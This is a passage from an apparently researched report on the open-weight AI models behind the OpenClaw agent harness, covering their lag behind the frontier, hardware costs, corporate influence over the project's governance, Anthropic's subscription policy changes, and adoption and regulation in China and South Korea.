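Open-weight models can get much better without catching up, because the advances that help a follower usually help the leader too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this out in a simple model. A developer invests an amount *i* in computing for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with those operations performs:

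```
operations  = f_h(i)
performance = f_a(operations) = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)
```

Pilz and colleagues call the combined function f_c compute efficiency. It rises over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developer with the largest budget also moves ahead.

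Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite findings that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy almost 13-fold in two years.

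Suppose, for simplicity, that training efficiency rises tenfold every two years and that a new ability costs $1 billion to train today. A leading lab spends $1 billion on each model, a smaller company $100 million, and a research group $1 million.

| Year | Cost of the ability | Who can train it | What the leader's $1 billion now buys, at year 0 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Leader | $1 billion |
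| 2 | $100 million | Leader, smaller company | $10 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | Leader, smaller company | $100 billion |
| 6 | $1 million | All three | $1 trillion |

The research group eventually gets the ability. By then the leader has a model that would have cost a thousand times as much when the ability was new. The smaller company stays two years behind, however much it improves.

Pilz and colleagues then relax the model's assumptions, and some of the changes favour the leaders. Leaders have raised their budgets faster than others have, and they keep many of their algorithms secret. Custom chips may also make each operation cheaper for them. A performance ceiling favours the others, who can catch up once a leader cannot improve any further.

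Published weights can give developers abilities they could not train themselves. OpenClaw's contributors could never have paid to train Kimi K3, but they could use it from the day Moonshot released it. The relevant lag for them is how far Moonshot's models trail the best closed ones.

Moonshot's lag is also much shorter than the difference in training computation alone would predict. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as many training operations as Kimi K2.5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If algorithms halved the operations needed every nine months, the rate for image recognition, Moonshot would have needed about 32 months to match GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index in less than six months. Algorithms may improve faster for language models than for image recognition, but imitation probably explains much of the difference.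 Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and others work out how, partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A laboratory that relies on imitation has to wait for the leader to release something to imitate.

### When a constant lag matters

When there is a limit to how well a task can be done, an open-weight model's lag stops mattering once the model is good enough at it. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so newer digit readers add little. Moving a meeting to Friday is a similar task for an agent. Someone who needs an agent only for such tasks can ignore the frontier models and choose by price.

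Downloadable models can be much cheaper to use. AISI compared costs on security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On harder tasks, someone using the cheaper model could spend the savings on more attempts, but these help only if the model sometimes succeeds and somebody can recognise the correct result.

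A small lag matters a lot when the agent has an opponent. Pilz and colleagues cite financial trading, where a slight speed advantage can capture all the profit, and law, where one side's argument has to defeat the other's. If a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's, the weaker agent may lose on every deal, even if both are better than any agent available a year earlier. Communities that accept a constant lag would remain at a disadvantage in this kind of work.

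In security, the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without help, to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the risks of GLM-5.3. AISI, which sells no models, also treats the lag as preparation time. A shorter lag would give OpenClaw's owners a capable agent sooner but leave defenders less time to repair the owners' software.

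All these estimates are under a year, so the best open-weight models are frontier-adjacent, meaning they perform at a level the frontier reached no more than about a year earlier. This supports a central part of the community case, although volunteers did not train these models.

### Who makes open-weight models

Companies make nearly all the leading open-weight models. In China, these companies include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, the largest Chinese models before Moonshot's Kimi K3 were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and delivery company Meituan's LongCat-2.0, each with 1.6 trillion parameters. MiniMax, also Chinese, was planning one with 2.7 trillion. Amazon leads among American publishers of weights.

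Several companies publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released the closed GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. Meta, whose Llama models once led the field, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

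Open-weight companies also build products around their models. Moonshot AI has its own programming agent, Kimi Code, which its announcement *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends. The announcement also warns that K3's output can become "highly unstable" if a harness doesn't return all the model's earlier reasoning or if a user switches to K3 mid-session. Developers of open harnesses can deal with both problems, but models are not quite as interchangeable as the commodity argument implies.

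### Training by communities and public institutions

Some organisations have tried to train models without depending on a large company. Prime Intellect, a start-up, finished training the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet in November 2024. Thirty providers contributed computers, and up to 14 machines on three continents worked at once. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips exchange updates after every step. Prime Intellect let each machine work alone for many steps and then combined compressed updates, which greatly reduced the data they had to exchange.

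Public institutions have trained models at a larger scale on conventional clusters. Two universities and a national computing centre released Apertus, the Swiss national model, in September 2025. They trained its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Ai2's Olmo 3, from November 2025, has up to 32 billion parameters.

By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which allows a rough comparison of models' training compute. The figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

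| Model | Developer | Approximate training operations |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect and contributors | 0.06 × 10^24 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2, non-profit | 1 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public consortium | 6 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 6 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 66 × 10^24 |

INTELLECT-1 showed that training across scattered machines works, at about a hundredth of the scale of Kimi K2.5. Training Apertus on a public supercomputer took about as many operations as Moonshot used for a model that came close to GPT-5, yet Apertus performed roughly like Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024. Computing power was evidently not the only obstacle. Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, which is less efficient than Moonshot's design, and its developers excluded data whose owners had objected to its use. Moonshot also put much more effort into training its model to reason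 and use tools. A public institution could copy Moonshot's design, but it would need staff and money for repeated experiments as well as for the final run.

Smaller groups have had stronger results by starting from a company's weights. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 (May 2025) by training an Alibaba model further with reinforcement learning, using computing supplied by contributors around the world. This kind of training suits scattered machines because each can attempt tasks separately and send back the results. For INTELLECT-3, in November 2025, Prime Intellect started from one of Z.ai's base models and used 512 chips in a single cluster. Nous Research built the largest version of its Hermes 4 on Llama 3.1. These projects give communities real control over how a model behaves, but companies still do the most expensive stage of the work.

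Communities can also supply tools for training and testing. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their comparison with Prime Intellect's published software. Such tools make experiments cheaper for everyone, including the companies that are ahead.

### What it takes to run one

Downloading weights is free, but running the largest models is beyond any home computer. Moonshot's announcement gives Kimi K3 2.8 trillion parameters and a compact format, MXFP4, which stores each weight in four bits:

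```
2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits / 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1.4 terabytes
```

The format also stores an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Conversations in progress take additional memory.

| Machine | Memory available to the model | Share of Kimi K3's weights that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 gigabytes | 1% |
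| Home computer with a top graphics card | 32 gigabytes on the card | 2% |
| Server with eight Nvidia H100 chips | 640 gigabytes | 43% |
| Server with eight Nvidia B300 chips | 2,304 gigabytes | 155% |

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its weights form many separate groups, called experts, and the model selects 16 of 896 for each token. This saves calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. A home computer could keep all the weights on a large disk and read the parts needed for each token. Those parts take up about 52 gigabytes, and a fast disk reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so a token could take seven seconds and a 500-token reply almost an hour.

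One large rented server is enough to run Kimi K3. Dell lists its XE9780 server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible with the model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficiency, since a larger group of closely connected chips can serve many users faster.

Renting such a server makes little sense for one person. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $28,800 a month. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input. At that rate, a 178,000-token OpenClaw task like those in *Harness-Bench* would cost roughly 53 cents. The renter would have to run about 54,000 tasks a month, or 1,800 a day, before the server became cheaper. A company with hundreds of employees or a hosting company with many customers might run that many. Most individuals who choose Kimi K3 will therefore still send their prompts to somebody else's computers, but they can change hosts,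 which users of a closed model often cannot.

A model that runs entirely on a home computer has to be much smaller than the largest models. Qwen3.8-27B, stored at four bits per weight, needs about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on such a card took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models. The gap can still be large on difficult work, as it was for Qwen3.8-27B in Liu and Han's hardest tests.

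## Whether community projects stay independent of large firms

Owners can switch hosts or models only as long as someone keeps the harness working with all of them. For OpenClaw, that work falls to its maintainers, who review proposed changes and decide which to merge. A large firm can gain influence over such a project by hiring its maintainers, paying its bills, controlling its users' access to models, or building its code into a product that people use instead of the original, and all four happened to OpenClaw in its first year.

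### The hiring of OpenClaw's founder

In February 2026, when OpenClaw was less than three months old, *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder* (Lessin, Drew and Palazzolo) reported that OpenAI was negotiating to hire Steinberger and a few other maintainers. Steinberger announced the move in mid-February. The blog post *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes part of the announcement, in which he said his next goal was "an agent that even my mum can use" and that it would take "access to the very latest models and research".

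This reason counts against the community case, because Steinberger could already use any model on sale but still expected to do better inside a company that trains them. He may also have been reluctant to build another company. According to Fortune (2026), the "people stuff" of being a chief executive, such as board meetings, had worn him down at PSPDFKit.

The hire gave OpenAI no rights over the code. OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw," Steinberger wrote later. He still leads the project and also runs Claw Labs, an OpenAI team that works on improvements for both OpenClaw and OpenAI.

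However, OpenAI employs Steinberger, who writes much of OpenClaw. The project publishes daily reports on its maintainers, which a program compiles from GitHub and chat records (OpenClaw, *Reports And Data*). The 11 May report shows 737 commits, more than half of them by Steinberger (OpenClaw, 2026). The report from two weeks later shows 373, nearly two-thirds of them his (OpenClaw, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Maintainers' commits | Steinberger | Second-largest contributor | Share of the top two |
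|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 737 | 387 | Gideon Adegbesan, 302 | 93% |
| 25 May | 373 | 240 | Vincent Koc, 67 | 82% |

Commits on 11 May had a Gini coefficient of about 0.95 across the 45 people with maintainer access, close to the maximum. A single day exaggerates the inequality, because anyone who was busy elsewhere counts as zero. Commits also vary in size, and some of Steinberger's that day were routine code tidying. The individual figures for 11 May add up to 737, so the total apparently leaves out commits by the hundreds of contributors without maintainer access. Even so, if OpenAI gave Steinberger other work, OpenClaw would lose its most active programmer.

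### Who pays, who governs and who can merge code

OpenClaw had very little formal governance when OpenAI hired its founder, Steinberger. Li and colleagues found that it had no steering committee, no security response team and no requirement to review skills before they appeared on ClawHub. The OpenClaw Foundation, which Steinberger promised when he announced his move, was meant to provide that governance. It is now a registered American charity, and OpenClaw's README lists it as the copyright holder.

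OpenClaw's launch statement lists ten paid staff, six of them engineers, and four major donors: the University of Michigan, OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. The university gave the most, but the statement does not give the amounts or list the board. Dave Morin, who founded the investment firm Offline Ventures, was the board's first outside member and signed the statement with Steinberger.

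Besides its donation, OpenAI pays Steinberger, supplies computing for the project's own use of models and provides a tool that looks for security flaws in the code. It has also promised to keep OpenClaw open and independent, but the statement describes no way to enforce the promise. Blacksmith supplies machines for testing, and Vercel, Cloudflare, Convex and GitHub provide infrastructure. Morin defended this kind of arrangement in This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), arguing that to last, an open-source project needs a legal entity, wealthy sponsors and maintainers.

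Several firms also pay people to maintain OpenClaw. The two May reports give the employers of 32 of the 45 people with access:

| Employer | People with maintainer access |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw Foundation | 7, including Steinberger |
| Microsoft | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 |
| Tencent | 3 |
| Atlassian | 2 |
| Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat | 1 each |
| Various, for "community maintainers" | 10 |

The reports classify the first 22 people as "core staff", but 15 of them work for outside companies. Steinberger is a sixteenth, because OpenAI employs him, although the reports list him under the foundation. Core staff also do most of the daily work. On Saturday 23 May, OpenClaw (2026) recorded activity by 16 maintainers, 14 of them core staff.

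No outside company comes close to a majority. OpenAI, counting Steinberger, and Microsoft have four people each. Microsoft, Tencent and Nvidia would have reason to object if OpenAI tried to steer the project towards its own models. On 11 May, an OpenAI employee merged a change that made ChatGPT the default way to log in to OpenAI's models. This was more convenient for OpenAI's customers but did not disadvantage other companies' models.

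Formal authority is much more concentrated than employment. OpenClaw's copy of its contributor guide on Hugging Face lists Steinberger as "Benevolent Dictator", a half-joking title that open-source programmers give to a founder with the final say. The foundation confirmed in its statement that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Under OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook*, maintainers should discuss large changes, new settings and the addition or removal of plug-ins before merging them, and only an administrator can approve a new repository. Steinberger is one of the administrators. The foundation can protect OpenClaw's licence and pay its staff, but Steinberger, who makes the main technical decisions, works for a company that sells models and agents.

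### Access to Claude through outside harnesses

OpenClaw's users depend on model companies more directly than the foundation does. The first version ran on Claude, and many owners kept using Anthropic's model through a subscription. Anthropic accepts either an API key, which is billed per token, or a subscription login, which has a flat monthly fee starting at $20 and limits on use. Owners preferred the subscription because an agent that works around the clock can use far more tokens than a person typing into a chat window.

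Anthropic first caused confusion when it changed its documentation to forbid using subscription logins in other tools. Users protested, and Anthropic replied that nothing was changing, according to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* (Engineer's Codex). By late March, Hugging Face was offering open-weight models, in *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), to people whose OpenClaw, Pi and OpenCode agents could no longer use Claude through their subscriptions.

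The clearest break came in April, when Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover outside harnesses. Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced the change late on Friday the 3rd, and it took effect the next day. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes an email in which Anthropic named OpenClaw and offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee. Subscribers could still use Claude in OpenClaw if they paid by the token.

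Cherny gave two reasons, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used these tools, and its computing capacity was limited, so it was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API. Heavy use by agents can slow the service for other users, and Anthropic had already introduced stricter limits at busy times.

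According to The Next Web (2026), Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open-source rivals. By then he worked for OpenAI, a competitor that lets people use its subscriptions with OpenClaw.

The Next Web reported that the change raised heavy users' costs by up to 50 times. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst with a demanding workload put the new cost at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month.

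In May, Anthropic announced a compromise. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), it was a new monthly credit that subscribers could spend in harnesses such as OpenClaw, and OpenAI saw a chance to win over dissatisfied users. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, gave the credit as $20, $100 or $200 a month, depending on the plan. Anthropic would have charged this use at full API prices. Zed estimated that a subscription had previously bought 15 to 30 times as much use as the same money spent through the API.

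A rough calculation shows the difference. On Zed's estimate, a $20 subscription had covered work that would have cost $300 to $600 at API prices. OpenClaw's average task in *Harness-Bench* cost about 15 cents:

```
subscription:  $300 to $600 / $0.15 = 2,000 to 4,000 tasks a month
credit:        $20 / $0.15          = about 130 tasks a month
```

The 15 cents is an average over ten models. Tasks on Claude may well cost more, but the ratio between the two lines would stay the same.

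Under the May plan, people who typed instructions into Claude Code could have kept using their subscription, but those who reached it through Zed would have had to use the credit. Critics could fairly call this favouritism, since the charge depended on which program sent the request. However, the credit would also have applied to Anthropic's own command `claude -p`, which runs Claude Code automatically without a conversation. This fits Anthropic's explanation that automated use was straining a service it had priced for people at a keyboard. Anthropic may have wanted both to favour its own program and to reduce that strain.

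Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start, and never put it into effect. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, third-party apps still draw on subscription limits, and since 7 October some of the more expensive plans have also included monthly API credits. The notice does not name OpenClaw. But Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending requests through users' subscriptions, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice. Users may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that runs inside another company's product.

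Anthropic could therefore make OpenClaw much more expensive overnight for people who wanted to use Claude, but it could not stop their agents from running. Owners could pay by the token, move to OpenAI or switch to an open-weight model. Their freedom to leave depended on having good alternatives. If every leading laboratory had imposed the same rule at the same time, owners would have had to choose between paying full price and using an open-weight model several months behind the frontier.

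### Companies' products built on OpenClaw

Nvidia was among the first large companies to build on OpenClaw. In March 2026 it launched NemoClaw, a package that installs OpenClaw, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models and OpenShell, a program that restricts what an agent can do. Users can run all of it on a single machine, so no model provider can cut the agent off. Nvidia makes its money selling chips, so it has little need to control the agent. Cadence, Siemens, Synopsys and Dassault Systèmes, which make engineering software, are using NemoClaw to build agents for chip design and simulation.

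In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus because of its security risks. But by May the company was testing an OpenClaw-based program called ClawPilot internally, and in June it announced Microsoft Scout, a set of office agents built on OpenClaw's code. Each agent has its own identity on a company's network, so administrators can control its access separately from an employee's. Microsoft contributes some of its improvements back to OpenClaw and is working with the project on a Windows app.

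Smaller businesses also announced versions of OpenClaw. In February, AI.com advertised during the Super Bowl and promised a secure version that anyone could use. Willison (2026) found that visitors could only reserve a name and thought the product looked like "vaporware", meaning it existed only in its advertising. According to a company profile, Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation*, Red Hat announced a version for businesses in September.

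These products bring the community's work to people who would never install OpenClaw themselves, and they give companies a reason to pay maintainers. They also move decisions away from the community, because Microsoft and the employer choose the features, model and settings that an office worker gets in Scout. The MIT licence lets Microsoft keep any of its changes private, so the commercial version could become better than the free one. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Steinberger described companies as usually keeping their own modified copy "and not caring", rather than contributing back.

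### What happened to fifteen other frameworks

OpenClaw is too young to show how company involvement affects a project over several years. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, examined 15 older projects, all frameworks for building agents. Three of the four researchers work at Cisco, which sells networking equipment and software. They collected each project's public GitHub history up to March 2026, a total of 808,042 stars, 73,997 pull requests and 86,241 commits. After they removed automated accounts, 12,594 code contributors remained.

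They calculated the number of contributors per 1,000 stars to see how much of a project's publicity turned into work. They also counted the contributors who named an employer on their GitHub profiles. To measure retention, they checked how many of the people who first contributed within 180 days of a project's creation contributed again, usually within a year.

| Framework | Contributors per 1,000 stars | Contributors who name a company | Early contributors who returned | Suspicious stars |
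|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | 42.3 | 44.5% | 64% | under 5% |
| LangChain | 41.2 | 37.7% | about 45% | under 5% |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 25.9 | 52.5% | 69% (by day 150) | under 5% |
| Microsoft Semantic Kernel | 22–23 | 49.2% | 68% | under 5% |
| AutoGPT | 9.4 | 28.1% | under 35% | 16.8% |
| Langflow | 4.8 | 39.5% | – | 27.7% |

Microsoft's Agent Framework and Semantic Kernel kept the most early contributors, but many of those people seem to have been contributing as part of their jobs. At least 58 per cent of Agent Framework's early contributors and 42 per cent of Semantic Kernel's had a visible connection to Microsoft. For the average project, only 15 per cent had a connection to the organisation behind it. High retention can reflect company staffing, and it could disappear if the company moved its employees elsewhere. Microsoft has already changed course once. In October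 2025 it released a preview of Agent Framework to succeed both Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, another of its frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably drew contributors away from Semantic Kernel.

LangChain shows that a project can keep contributors without employing them. About 1 per cent of its 569 early contributors worked for the company behind it, yet nearly half contributed again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they returned because their own products relied on LangChain. Many companies now rely on OpenClaw in the same way, which gives them a reason to maintain it even if OpenAI loses interest.

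Company backing did not guarantee a large community. OpenAI's own agent framework had 438 contributors, below the median of 618 for the 15 projects. IBM agreed to buy Langflow's parent company in February 2025. Langflow tripled its stars in its third year but still had the second-lowest ratio of contributors to stars.

Langflow also had the highest proportion of suspicious stars. Zhang and colleagues flagged a star if it showed at least two of three signs: an account no more than a week old, an empty profile, and a burst of at least 50 stars for the same project within an hour. Most of Langflow's flagged stars came from accounts created the same day they starred the project. AutoGPT's came mainly in bursts, during the excitement of April 2023.

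These signs cannot distinguish fraud from a sudden wave of real interest. OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in four days, an average of 625 an hour, which is more than twelve times the threshold for a burst. Under these rules, anyone with an empty profile who starred the project during a typical hour of that surge would have looked suspicious, including newcomers who had joined GitHub to follow it. The study did not cover OpenClaw, so it does not show how many of the project's stars are genuine.

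Even if every star is genuine, OpenClaw had only about five contributors per 1,000 stars in late April, close to Langflow's ratio. The comparison is harsh on OpenClaw because it attracts ordinary users who cannot program, while almost everyone interested in a framework can. But it does suggest that OpenClaw's large star count is not evidence of an equally large workforce that could take over from its paid maintainers.

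AI has also made contributions a less reliable measure of a project's independence. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that some people used automated systems to submit hundreds of pull requests. Others copied someone else's pull request to earn badges, which the project awarded for merged contributions and the maintainers treated as a sign of trust. The maintainers now look for evidence of thought and testing, such as screenshots and a record of the contributor's conversation with an agent. They also rewrite promising but flawed submissions, so a merged contribution from an outsider may include substantial work by a paid maintainer.

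Work on the project has slowed since the spring. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 16,832 commits in May and 7,124 in June. The project's totals for mid-July and late August imply roughly 8,000 commits a month over the summer, still almost four times the December 2025 figure.

### Linux and the right to copy

The foundation has good reason to present Linux as a model. Companies employ most of the programmers who now write the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, yet no single company controls it. Chip makers, cloud providers and phone manufacturers all need the kernel to work on their products, so each pays for improvements that the others can use. OpenClaw, whose maintainers come from Microsoft, OpenAI, Tencent and elsewhere, is beginning to look similar.

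Linux has some protections that OpenClaw lacks. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, works for the Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded by many competing companies, so none of them employs him. The kernel's licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes, whereas OpenClaw's does not. Model companies can also change their terms for OpenClaw users overnight, whereas a chip maker cannot remotely withdraw a processor it has sold.

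The Linux Foundation has applied its approach to agents as well. In December 2025 Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over three projects from companies:

- Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools and data
- Block's harness Goose
- OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for files that tell programming agents how to work on a project

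By February 2026 the new foundation had 146 members, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chaired its governing board. Large firms have a lot of influence there. But because many competitors fund the foundation, its work could continue if one of them left, and Anthropic can no longer change the protocol's ownership or licence on its own. OpenClaw has a separate foundation, which depends more on one company and one person.

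If that arrangement failed, the licence would let anyone copy OpenClaw's code and continue it as an independent project, known as a fork. GitHub counted 81,000 forks in August, but very few are rival projects, because programmers routinely create a fork just to propose a change. A serious fork would need people to maintain the code, respond to security reports and run a skill registry. Microsoft or Tencent could staff this more easily than a group of volunteers could, and each already employs people who know the code.

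Individual owners have the simpler option of moving their agents' memory and skill files to Hermes Agent or to a harness small enough for one person to maintain. They would mainly lose the chat channels and apps that only a large project can support.

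## How open agents spread across countries

OpenClaw's licence gives a programmer in Lagos or Wuxi the same rights as Microsoft, but people in different countries have used those rights very differently. Many only run agents. Fewer adapt them, for example by connecting OpenClaw to a local messaging app or selling a hosted version, and fewer still produce the models and the core code. Use spread quickly during 2026 and China became a centre for adapting agents, but American and Chinese companies still made most of the strongest models.

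### The "lobster" craze in China

People in China could not follow OpenClaw's original instructions because the state blocks WhatsApp, for which Steinberger built the first version, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. Chinese developers instead connected the harness to domestic models, such as DeepSeek's, and to Chinese messaging apps. In March 2026, Tencent added a "Clawbot" to its messaging app, WeChat (Global Voices, *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw*, 2026).

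Enthusiasts called running an agent "raising a lobster", after OpenClaw's logo. Fortune (2026) reports that in early March nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install the software on their laptops. Elsewhere, a cottage industry emerged to help with installation, which suggests that many people wanted an agent but could not set one up alone.

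Companies soon offered easier versions of OpenClaw. In late February, MiniMax launched MaxClaw, which runs OpenClaw on MiniMax's servers. TechNode's *OpenClaw sparks boom as Chinese firms race into the AI agent era* (2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, worked with Alibaba's cloud business on a version that companies could run without their own hardware. Tencent, Moonshot and the retailer JD.com also had versions.

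Several of these companies sell models or computing power, so they could earn money from a harness they gave away. *Lobster buffet* (2026), a report by the broadcaster CNBC, found that the craze had made Chinese models more popular. MiniMax's shares rose nearly 640 per cent in the two months after its stock market listing, and the company became worth more than Baidu, once the favourite to lead Chinese AI. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the episode fits the argument that free harnesses, in this case one written by an Austrian programmer, increase demand for models.

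By 12 March more people were using OpenClaw in China than in the United States, according to figures from the security company SecurityScorecard, cited by CNBC. SecurityScorecard examines networks from outside, so it may count rented servers, which are often visible from the internet, more fully than laptops at home. Chinese companies were promoting installation on rented servers. The figures are therefore good evidence that OpenClaw spread widely in China, but weaker evidence that it had more users there than in the United States.

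Much of the enthusiasm faded. By early April, Global Voices reported that many people had found a local agent too slow to set up, too difficult and too expensive. Steinberger has described a lasting difference in attitudes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* quotes him, via Bloomberg, as saying that some American companies might fire an employee for using OpenClaw, while many Chinese ones might fire an employee for not using it. This is one person's impression, and it does not describe Chinese state employers, which were soon telling staff to keep the software off their computers.

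### Subsidies and restrictions in China

Local governments saw OpenClaw as a way to attract new businesses, particularly "one-person companies", whose founders use agents for work that would otherwise need staff. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft support measures on 7 March. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) reports that five other districts and development zones, in Wuxi, Changshu, Hefei, Hangzhou and Nanjing, released similar drafts within about a week. The most generous draft offered up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) per recipient.

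Project subsidies in Shenzhen went up to 2 million yuan, and seed funding, which usually means investment in return for a share of the company, went up to 10 million. Caixin's *Chinese cities race to build AI agent hubs around OpenClaw* (2026) gives these figures and a maximum subsidy of 5 million yuan in Wuxi. Shanghai held a competition for developers. Longgang also offered free computing, accommodation and cheap offices, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. Nearly all this support was for running OpenClaw or building on it, so it encouraged use and adaptation but did little for the project's core code. The measures were drafts, and a maximum per company doesn't show how much a district eventually paid.

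Within days of the first drafts, central authorities acted to limit the risks. Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Bloomberg's sources, in a report that appeared as The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), described several levels of restriction:

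- Some employees could not install it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the employer's network.
- One source said that the ban also covered the families of military personnel.
- Some notices required only that staff obtain approval first.
- Several organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal.

OpenClaw needs broad access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. A bank employee who connected it to work email could expose customers' records to anyone who could mislead the agent. China's central bank issued its own warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

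The government gave everyone else safety advice rather than a ban. On 11 March a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises. The Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*, recommends that offices keep agents on a separate part of the network and store full logs of their actions. It advises programmers to run OpenClaw in a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one), deny it administrator rights and require human approval for important operations. Eleven days later, the national computer emergency centre and an industry association published advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers, partly because anyone could reach many installations over the public internet, as Cui (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

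Local promotion of OpenClaw did not necessarily conflict with central caution. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* argues that central authorities had no single policy on OpenClaw in March and seemed to tolerate local experiments. They mainly objected to employees of sensitive organisations installing it without supervision. Shenzhen's administration was meanwhile using a "digital employee" nicknamed "Government Lobster", which ran on a government network with existing cloud security, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

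Since then, national policy has moved towards promoting agents under state supervision. On 8 May, three central bodies issued guidelines that set out 19 uses for agents and made safety and controllability one of their principles, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The uses include banking and online government services, according to a University of Hong Kong summary, *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026). Two months after restricting OpenClaw in banks and government offices, Beijing was encouraging agents in the same sectors. The guidelines cover agents in general, so they do not necessarily allow a bank employee to install OpenClaw.

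Beijing also treats some agent companies as strategic assets. China Policy's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that in April it blocked a foreign company's purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a plan that Chongqing's city government published in July, aims for more than 90 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2030. Chinese companies' products alone could meet that target, so it does not guarantee a large role for community software.

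### South Korea, South-East Asia and Africa

In South Korea, the first prominent restrictions came from companies. In early February, the search company Naver, the messaging company Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun told employees not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao said it wanted to protect its information. Financial News (2026) described this as the first time Korean companies had formally banned a particular AI tool since the restrictions on DeepSeek a year earlier.

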